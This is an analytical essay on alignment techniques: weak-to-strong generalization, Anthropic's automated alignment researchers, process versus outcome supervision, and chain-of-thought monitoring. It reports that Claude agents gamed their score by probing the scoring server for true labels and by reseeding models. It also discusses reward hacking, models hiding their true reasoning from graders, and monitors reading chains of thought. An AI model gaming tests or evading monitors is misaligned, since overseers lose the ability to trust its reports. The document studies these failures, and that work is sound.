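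A level 4 grade does not mean that a method works well. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI believed that the thumbs-up data and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check. ARGO later exposed a similar problem in a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary users. Under one rubric, concrete, usable content scored highly "even if minor inaccuracies" came with it.

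The grade also doesn't show that OpenAI kept RLHF for its inventors' reasons. Stiennon and colleagues worked on it partly because they worried that more powerful systems would make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep the method. Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A lab would want that improvement in its products whoever ran its alignment team, so RLHF's survival is a poor guide to what happens to methods that don't immediately improve products.

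## Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the Superalignment team used a small model in place of human supervisors to measure how much a supervisor's mistakes limit a more capable student model. This let the team run experiments without waiting for a superhuman model.

The method relies on abilities that large models already have. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate which judgment people want, not teach the model to judge code, and labels with many mistakes might be enough for that. But the training rewards the model for copying the labels, so it may learn the mistakes too.

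### The experiment

For a typical task, the researchers did the following:

1. They split a dataset in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the true labels of the first half. This model was the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled the second half. Its labels were usually probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that an answer is correct, and some pointed the wrong way.
3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on these weak labels.
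4. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on true labels. They called its score the strong ceiling.

The language models all came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

The main measure was performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

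PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as true ones. A side experiment on image recognition gives a simple example. The supervisor, an old network called AlexNet, classified 56.6 percent of the test photos correctly. A student built on a much better vision model reached 64.2 percent after training on AlexNet's labels, and 74.9 percent after training on the true ones:

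PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.42

Another student in the same experiment had a higher PGR of 0.58 but an accuracy of only 60.7 percent, because its ceiling was 63.7 percent. So PGR measures how much of a student's own ability the weak labels bring out, rather than how accurate the student is. It is also noisy when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the gap is two points, a one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

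### Results on language, chess and reward modelling

The researchers built the language tasks by turning 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In the third task, which used OpenAI's own training data for ChatGPT's reward models, the student had to predict which of two answers a human labeler had preferred.

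| Task | PGR from fine-tuning on weak labels alone | Most successful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss: median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when supervisor and student were close in size | Training through intermediate models: higher PGR, especially for larger students |
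| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations: about 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

Students almost always beat their supervisors, though the researchers had no obvious reason to expect this from plain fine-tuning. With a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones on the language tasks, but less in chess. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

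The researchers had some success in chess with bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one. They used two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest. This was a small-scale test of the team's plan to have each generation of aligned AI help align the next. In early experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

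The reward modelling result matters most for the method's original purpose. Leike discussed it in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, given at the time of the ICML machine learning conference in July 2024. He said he didn't "actually care that much about" the language tasks. He really cared about reward modelling, where the lines on the chart were mostly flat, and he took this as some evidence that RLHF would not scale. If people eventually become weak supervisors and strong models learn from them as poorly as these students did, RLHF will leave much of the models' ability unused. Leike acknowledged that this was reasoning by analogy, since people are not small models and can still usually tell a good chatbot answer from a bad one.

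The researchers raised PGR on reward modelling to between 0.3 and 0.4 by first training the student on the text of the conversations without the human preferences, then stopping the main training when the student was most accurate. Finding that point required the true labels, so the second step couldn't be used in the situation the method is meant for.

### The confidence loss

The largest gains came from a change to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Plain fine-tuning penalises the student whenever its prediction differs from the weak label. The auxiliary confidence loss also rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the supervisor disagrees:

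L = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's predicted probability moves away from a target. The weight α sets how much the student's own opinion counts. The formula amounts to training the student on a mixture of the two targets:

Target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own rounded answer

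Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30 percent chance of being correct, while the student gives it 80 percent. The confidence loss rounds the student's estimate up to 1 and, with α at 0.75, sets the new target at 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Plain fine-tuning would have pulled the student's estimate down towards 0.3, but the confidence loss keeps it close to 0.8.

The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student learned the task from the supervisor before its own predictions carried much weight. They also chose the rounding threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch rounded up to 1, because half the true answers in their datasets were "yes". Without such a rule, a student could become very confident by answering "yes" to everything.

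That rule also limits the loss to tasks with a few possible answers, where the researchers know roughly how common each one is. This excludes writing essays or computer programs. Small students trained with the loss did slightly worse than those trained with plain fine-tuning. When OpenAI announced *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, it wrote that the approach "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". The researchers described their techniques as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

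### What the analogy leaves out

The researchers identified two differences between their experiment and the real problem, both of which could make the results look too good.

One limitation is that future models may find it much easier to imitate their supervisors than the students in the experiment did. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a superhuman model would be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. The students had no comparable practice at imitating small language models. The largest students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, even though all were trained to match the supervisors' labels. This result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human supervisors.

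The other difference is that the strong models had probably already seen people do the tasks well. Internet text contains many correct answers to simple science questions, so weak labels may only have elicited what GPT-4 had already learned. Future models will not have human-written examples of superhuman answers to learn from. The image experiment partly addresses this worry, because its students had learned from unlabelled images and still outperformed AlexNet. But recognising objects in photos is very different from judging whether a superhuman system's research is honest.

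The experiment also stopped before the last stage of RLHF. The researchers measured how accurately a student predicted human preferences, but did not use it as a reward model to train another model. Since reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's flaws, a high PGR would not have shown that the student was safe to use this way. They listed this test as future work, along with checking whether children of about eight or nine could supervise a strong model with similar results.

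### When a student can beat its teacher

Theoretical work since then has clarified why the student must be free to disagree. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on how much better than its teacher a student can become at classification:

Student's error ≥ teacher's error − C · √(disagreement between student and teacher)

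C is a positive constant. KL divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities, measures both the errors and the disagreement. If the student agrees with the teacher completely, the last term is zero and the student can't be better than the teacher. If disagreement falls to a quarter of its earlier value, the largest possible improvement halves.

Fine-tuning on weak labels reduces the disagreement between student and teacher, so the more closely the student fits the labels, the less room it has to outperform the teacher. In the 2023 experiments, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall before it had gone through the data once, because it was starting to fit the teacher's errors. The confidence loss reduces this problem because its target includes the student's own predictions, so the student can fit the target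 well and still disagree with the teacher.

Disagreement alone isn't enough, though. Yao and colleagues proved a matching upper limit, under which the student can also be worse than its teacher by the same amount. The outcome depends on whether the student departs from the teacher in the right places. They also extended earlier work to get a more optimistic result for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a category. Under an added assumption about the models' confidence, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the size of the disagreement between student and teacher.

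"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also studied calibration. A well-calibrated model is right, for instance, 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. A student that closely imitates its supervisor inherits most of the supervisor's miscalibration, so an overconfident supervisor tends to produce an overconfident student. The confidence loss could add to the overconfidence, since it rewards certainty whether or not the student is right.

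I think the method is a sound way to bring out knowledge a model already has, provided the training stops short of full imitation and the student's own judgment is good. But neither condition is easy to check without true labels, and the classification theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will improve. Someone supervising a superhuman model would need other evidence that the model was correcting their mistakes when it disagreed with them.

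### OpenAI after May 2024

For grading, the method counts as present if a more capable model trains on a weaker supervisor's labels, or on a corrected version of them, to outperform that supervisor.

When OpenAI launched the method, it released code and set up a $10 million grants programme for research on aligning superhuman AI, with a particular interest in this approach. It also moved more than $2 million into the grants from prizes that Burns had announced in his talk on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The paper appeared in the ICML proceedings in late July 2024, two months after OpenAI dissolved the team, but the research had been done the previous year.

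Researchers elsewhere took up the method, though their work doesn't count towards OpenAI's grade. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which studies what happens when the data changes between training and use, lists several extensions by other groups. One adjusts the confidence loss automatically during training, and others combine several weak supervisors or have models debate before the student learns from them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model critiques the strong model's answers instead of labelling them. It only has to suggest a useful direction for revision, which is easier than judging the whole task. Leike had proposed combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight in a blog post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, and expected labs to use both in practice.

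OpenAI's later statements about alignment address the same problem but don't name the method. *How we think about safety and alignment*, written after the o1 reasoning model, discusses scalable oversight and AI-written critiques. It also suggests keeping a "favorable balance" between the strength of the training signal, such as a reward model, and that of the model being trained. That would avoid having a weak supervisor, whereas the Superalignment team had wanted to learn how to manage with one.

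In September 2026 Pachocki called generalization "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment" and wrote that OpenAI had no satisfactory theory of it. He named two main classes of alignment training in practical use. One uses AI evaluators in reinforcement learning, and the other builds on what a model learned in pretraining, for example by adding data that encourages aligned behaviour. Neither requires a student to outperform a weaker teacher. OpenAI could still be studying weak-to-strong generalization as a smaller research project, since Pachocki was describing only the major classes.

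OpenAI has also studied whether reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improves a model's behaviour more broadly. This continues the research on generalization in the 2023 plan, but the experiment uses a different method and does not focus on the supervisor's strength.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Leike, Kirchner and Burns joined Anthropic, where researchers returned to weak-to-strong generalization. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied whether AI agents could improve the method with little human help. Kirchner and Leike were among the five authors. The project combined two parts of the Superalignment plan by using weak-to-strong generalization as a test problem for an automated alignment researcher, which the Superalignment team had aimed to build.

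They called the task "weak-to-strong supervision" and allowed a wider range of techniques than the 2023 paper, including some that did not depend on generalization. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with about half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, much like the reward modelling task that had produced poor results in 2023.

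Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Then nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on the problem for five days. Each agent had an isolated workspace where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

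The comparison with people is imperfect because the two researchers were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were partly selecting for whatever scored well on that test. Even so, the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is very large, and the agents succeeded in several directions the authors had expected to fail.

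One of the simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on the full dataset at a lower learning rate. A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It used a pattern inside the student that seemed to track which answer was better, and gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher's label. It then adjusted the student so that its preference didn't depend on the order of the two answers. Like the confidence loss, this method uses the student's own knowledge to determine how much to rely on the teacher's labels.

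Giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction helped a lot. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that they still achieved almost three times the human PGR. The agents did worse with a fixed workflow, because they could no longer run a small experiment before committing to a large one.

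Wen and colleagues tested whether the new methods worked elsewhere by applying two of the best to maths and coding tasks. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves.

| Method | Chat preferences | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human-tuned method | 0.23 | Not stated | About half of 0.47 |
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | Not stated | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

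The second method relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and this student was much weaker at judging code than maths. The theory suggests the same explanation, since a student with poor judgment will disagree with its teacher when the teacher is right.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their PGR without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and had the student choose it without using the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, and identified which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right.

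Some agents extracted true labels from the scoring server. For each of the five test examples they were least sure about, they changed only that prediction and submitted again. If the PGR rose, the new answer was correct. Other agents trained many copies of a model with different random starting points and kept the one that scored highest by chance.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and when they blocked one trick, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Anthropic said it had detected and disqualified the cheating entries, so they don't explain the 0.97.

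Using PGR to guide the research has a deeper problem. Calculating it requires true labels, but weak-to-strong generalization is meant for tasks where nobody has any. Agents can therefore improve the method only on tasks that don't strictly need it, and the result may not transfer to those that do. Anthropic's longer-term idea was that a method that worked across many domains could help train automated researchers to judge "fuzzier" work, such as planning a research project. The mixed results on coding suggest that the agents had not yet found such a method.

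### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about which chat answers were more helpful. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

The method treats each weak label as evidence that may be wrong and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the strong model's own prediction. It then trains the strong model on the corrected labels and repeats the correction twice, using the model's improved predictions. On the small Qwen models, it recovered 78% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels (a PGR of 0.78).

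A simplified example shows how the correction works. Suppose that the teacher is right 80 percent of the time on a certain kind of question, and says that answer A is better. The strong model, before any training, gives A only a 10 percent chance. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(A is better) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

The method would now favour B over the teacher's label. But if the strong model gives A a 50 percent chance, the result is 0.8. The teacher's label then stands, right or wrong, and the strong model learns little beyond what the teacher could already do.

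According to Wen and colleagues, something like the second case happened with Sonnet 4. When they asked the base model to choose between two answers from the production data, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspected they had failed to draw out what the model knew, because they had asked only for a one-word choice between A and B, without letting the model reason first or comparing the probability it assigned to each full answer. They also warned that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets where they were discovered.

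That explanation is plausible, and one trial of one idea can't rule out the approach. Anthropic's shorter account describes the method as the agents' "most effective", but the technical report lists two higher scores, 0.93 and 0.97, so better candidates may not have been tested. The report also doesn't identify the model that supplied the weak labels for Sonnet 4, and it gives the result in points instead of PGR, so it is hard to compare with the earlier figures.

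I would still give this trial more weight than the 0.97 because it is the closest anyone has come to using the method on a commercial model's real training data, and the method didn't help. In OpenAI's earlier tests, student models recovered only about a tenth of the gap on ChatGPT preference data, so the method has now done poorly at two labs on the kind of data that matters most for training assistants. Weak labels may not help much if a model's opinions about such data are hard to draw out.

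### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which assigned agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models for up to 48 hours.

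The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, and the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

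The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, which may have been a side effect of the improvements. The study's check on general abilities did not flag these drops because it could reliably detect only declines of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Cheating was less common than the April study suggested it might be. The agents now submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples, so they could not extract labels one at a time. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for retraining the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

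In most of this study, a strong AI was improving much weaker ones, the reverse of weak-to-strong generalization. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 instead worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

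This result is more encouraging for production models than the Sonnet 4 trial, but the method was different. Sonnet 5 built training data from simple templates and public datasets, and the stronger model did not have to overcome a weaker teacher's mistaken labels. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, whereas the 2023 paper had studied enormous gaps. Sonnet 5 chose its winner using the same audit that produced the 65 percent figure, which probably inflates the score. Anthropic noted that it had not tested whether such gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

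### A grade for each lab

**OpenAI was at level 3 in December 2023 and has provisionally been at level 0 since August 2024.** The Superalignment team had fine-tuned the pretrained version of GPT-4, which meets the definition of level 3, though only on research tasks. The July 2024 conference paper is the last clear sign of the method at the company. A system card or an unpublished experiment could raise the level 0 grade.

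**Anthropic was at level 3 in April 2026.** Wen and colleagues developed the method further and tried it on Sonnet 4. They reported no benefit, and neither study indicates that Anthropic trains its released models this way, so the evidence does not support level 4. The Opus 4.8 experiment doesn't affect the grade because it did not use a weaker model's labels.

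## Process supervision

Process supervision is meant to prevent some of a supervisor's mistakes by having the supervisor check one step at a time, whereas weak-to-strong generalization is a way to train a model despite such mistakes.

### One solution scored both ways

Suppose a model has to add 16/64 and 1/2, and writes:

1. Cancel the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64, so 16/64 = 1/4.
2. 1/2 = 2/4.
3. 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/4.

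The answer is right, but the first step is invalid. Cancelling the 6s happens to work for 16/64, but it would turn 36/64, which is 9/16, into 3/4.

Outcome supervision checks only the final answer, 3/4, and gives the solution full marks, so training on that reward makes the model more likely to cancel digits again. Under process supervision, the first step counts as an error even though the answer is right.

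People can't mark every step a model writes, so researchers train a process reward model to do it. After each step, this model estimates the probability that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the estimates to get the probability that the whole solution is sound. With made-up but plausible numbers, the solution above would score:

0.10 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.10

A solution that divided the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 would do much better:

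0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94

When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, one bad step is enough to make it low. Many slightly uncertain steps also lower it, since five steps at 0.98 give 0.90 and twenty give 0.67. Some researchers therefore use the lowest step score instead, which worked best among the options compared in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025).

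The alternative is an outcome reward model, which learns from solutions labelled only by whether their final answers are right. Either kind of reward model can choose the best of many finished solutions or supply the reward for training the model that writes them. The reward model's errors matter much more in training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

### DeepMind's experiment with grade-school maths

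*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

The study measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error was the share of problems the model got wrong. Trace error was the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found a bad step in the written solution. The 16/64 solution would count as a trace error.

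The outcome-based model was given five worked examples, then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-based model was trained to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each model then generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model. To train the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels.

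| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of right answers, but the models trained only on right answers reached them by bad reasoning far more often. One such model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer of 12.

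The outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model at filtering out bad reasoning. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels, on which it had been trained, only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the model found it easier to recognise a sensible step than to work out the answer. The small difference in trace error between the two reward models, 4.4 against 3.5 percent, means little because the annotators often disagreed. For example, the 19.8 percent in the first row would be 7.9 percent if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7 percent if only one did.

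Outcome supervision also needed much less human-supplied text, with answers of one to four tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with hundreds for the written solutions. The researchers recommended it wherever a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process supervision elsewhere. They also expected the two to diverge more outside maths, because a wrong step rarely leads to the right number, but manipulating a user might well raise that user's reported satisfaction.

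### Let's Verify Step by Step

Six months later, Lightman and colleagues ran their comparison on MATH, a much harder set of problems. Their labelers read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They used "neutral" for ambiguous steps, such as those that were technically valid but subtly misleading. OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K, which covers about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

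The labelers stopped at the first wrong step. This kept the comparison fair, because a person without an answer key has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong, and marking where it is adds little work.

The researchers also preferred to show people "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their current process reward model rated highly but which ended in the wrong answer. The model had therefore missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller simulation, each label was about 2.6 times as useful with this selection as when solutions were chosen at random.

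For the main test, a model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems that the researchers had held back from training. Each reward model picked the solution it scored highest, and the problem counted as solved if that solution's final answer was right. The researchers repeated the test on 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to each.

| Selection method | MATH problems solved | Recent exam questions solved |
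|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |

On MATH, the process reward model solved 29 more of the 500 problems than the outcome reward model and 43 more than majority voting. Its lead grew when there were more solutions to choose from, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look right. The exam results make it unlikely that the reward model had memorised the test.

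The researchers pointed out that the main comparison was flawed because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger but drawn at random, while the process model's set contained many deliberately chosen hard cases. To remove this difference, they trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers.

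Process supervision still clearly beat outcome labels based on the final answer, which would have accepted the 16/64 solution, and those based on the large model's verdict on the whole solution, which would have rejected it. So knowing where a mistake occurred was useful in itself. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, and a reward model learns little from a label that only marks the whole attempt as wrong.

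The number of step labels explains most of the apparent conflict with the DeepMind study, in which Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000. Lightman and colleagues found that a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and outperformed it as the number of step labels grew.

Lightman and colleagues studied how well a reward model could choose among finished solutions. Neither the main test nor the simulation trained the model that wrote those solutions. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning to make it produce steps that the reward model would score highly, so they did not test whether the reward model would stay reliable under that kind of training.

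### The case for safety

OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), went further, claiming that the method directly trains a model to reason in ways people approve of. The experiment had trained only the model that judges solutions, so this was a prediction about what would happen if someone used that model to train the one that writes them.

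The argument behind the prediction is still serious. A model can learn to exploit outcome measures, just as it can learn to exploit human approval in RLHF. If people have to endorse every step, the model has less room to do this, and its reasoning should be easier to follow.

Uesato and colleagues gave a more precise version. An assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction over many conversations has an incentive to change the user's tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, judging whether it was a good thing to do, the assistant may still influence the user's tastes, but the action that did so gets no reward from the later high ratings, so training doesn't favour it.

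Researchers call the performance lost by making a model safer an "alignment tax", and a lab under commercial pressure may reject a safety method that has one. The process reward model solved more problems than the outcome reward model, so OpenAI wrote that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". A lab would then want to use it for its performance and would get the safety as well.

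That claim holds up for choosing among finished maths solutions. But it leaves out the cost of 800,000 human judgments, whereas a computer can check a final answer for almost nothing. It also compares only the reward models, not the systems trained with them, and most of the cost turned out to come from that training.

One problem with the safety argument itself was that people have to understand each step to endorse it. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of chip design, where an AI can improve the layout using measurements of power consumption and area, but anyone judging its individual decisions would need expert knowledge. For systems whose work nobody fully understands, process supervision has to be combined with scalable oversight.

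The other problem is that the steps a model writes may not be the steps it takes. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that most of a model's reasoning happens inside the network, where nobody can read it directly. A model rewarded for approved steps might learn to reason well, or it might learn to write what graders like while reaching its answer some other way, and its grades would look the same in both cases.

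### Step labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* (2023), published by other researchers seven months after the OpenAI paper, avoided the cost of human labels by training a process reward model on automatic ones. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that a model starts from a given step and finishes the solution many times. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step gets a label of 0.75.

The *Math-Shepherd* dataset was four times the size of PRM800K, and a reward model trained on it chose better solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. Part of the reason was that OpenAI's labelers had marked solutions from GPT-4, while this test used solutions from open models, which write differently.

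Automatic labelling still scores each step but removes the human endorsement that the safety argument depends on. Cancelling the digits in the 16/64 example does give 1/4, so almost every continuation from there would reach 3/4, and the bad step would get a label close to 1. The label measures whether a step helps reach the answer, which is outcome supervision applied earlier in the solution.

Later studies also gave reason to heed OpenAI's caveat about the maths domain. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search*, process reward models' scores tracked correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, which the models had been trained on, than on other maths tests. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared process and outcome reward models across 14 domains, and its results contradicted the "conventional wisdom" that process models are better.

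### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, the most detailed public account of trying process reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning. The paper describes a reasoning model trained mainly on outcomes. On maths and coding tasks, simple rules checked whether the final answer was correct and in the required format.

For each problem, the model wrote a group of solutions, and the training algorithm compared each reward with the group's average:

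Advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of four solutions are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right solutions get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes every step in the right solutions more likely, including any bad steps, and every step in the wrong solutions less likely.

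This crude signal worked very well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, solved 77.9 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, compared with 39.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built from the same base.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, lists its reasons for dropping them:

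- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- Using a model to reward steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the writer learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to keep up complicates the whole process.

OpenAI's 2023 experiment could not have revealed the last of these problems. It selected the best of 1,860 finished solutions, which gave errors in the reward model some chance to affect the result. In reinforcement learning, the model writing the solutions can learn to exploit those errors over thousands of rounds. DeepSeek's word "inevitably" is too strong, since it was describing its own attempts, but it had reason to expect trouble at that scale.

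Process supervision is also harder to apply to reasoning models such as R1, which often abandon a failed approach and start again. A reward model that multiplies step probabilities would give such a chain of thought a very low score because of the abandoned attempt, even though correcting the error made the solution succeed. DeepSeek also suspected that human-written solutions can limit a model's performance because they often leave out this reflection and checking.

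DeepSeek acknowledged that outcome rewards have limits on tasks such as writing, where no simple rule can determine whether the result is good and a model acting as judge is easier to exploit. It called reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge. These are largely the tasks for which Uesato and colleagues had recommended process supervision.

### OpenAI's rule against supervising the reasoning

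OpenAI's reasoning models also learn mainly from outcomes, and the company cites safety as a reason for not supervising the reasoning steps. In his September 2026 essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". The word "strived" suggests that the company may have made exceptions.

The rule is meant to protect chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour without rewarding or punishing that reasoning in training. Labs train a chatbot's answers to be polite and harmless, so a model with bad intentions has a reason to keep them out of its answers. But if training rewards only the result, the chain of thought just has to be useful for reaching it, so an intention to cheat can appear there openly.

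In an interview earlier in 2026 (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*), Pachocki compared reading a model's chain of thought with studying a network's internal activity. That activity is informative partly because nobody has trained it to look a certain way to an inspector. A chain of thought has the same advantage and is mostly in English.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explained why a model's chain of thought should contain useful information about its reasoning. In a transformer, the design behind almost all leading language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a token. A longer series of dependent steps has to pass through text the model has already written, so the model needs the chain of thought as working memory for hard enough tasks.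 On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning without needing to, which makes monitoring less dependable.

Models have often been open in their chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues cite examples containing phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". OpenAI uses the method as one of several defences, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and code review, according to its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

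The rule was also one reason OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki told his interviewer that showing it would eventually have forced OpenAI to train it to be helpful and harmless, like everything else the company ships. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because competitors could have used the visible reasoning to train their own models. Pachocki wrote that this motive was secondary, but there is no independent evidence of how the company weighed the two.

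### Does the rule contradict the 2023 recommendation?

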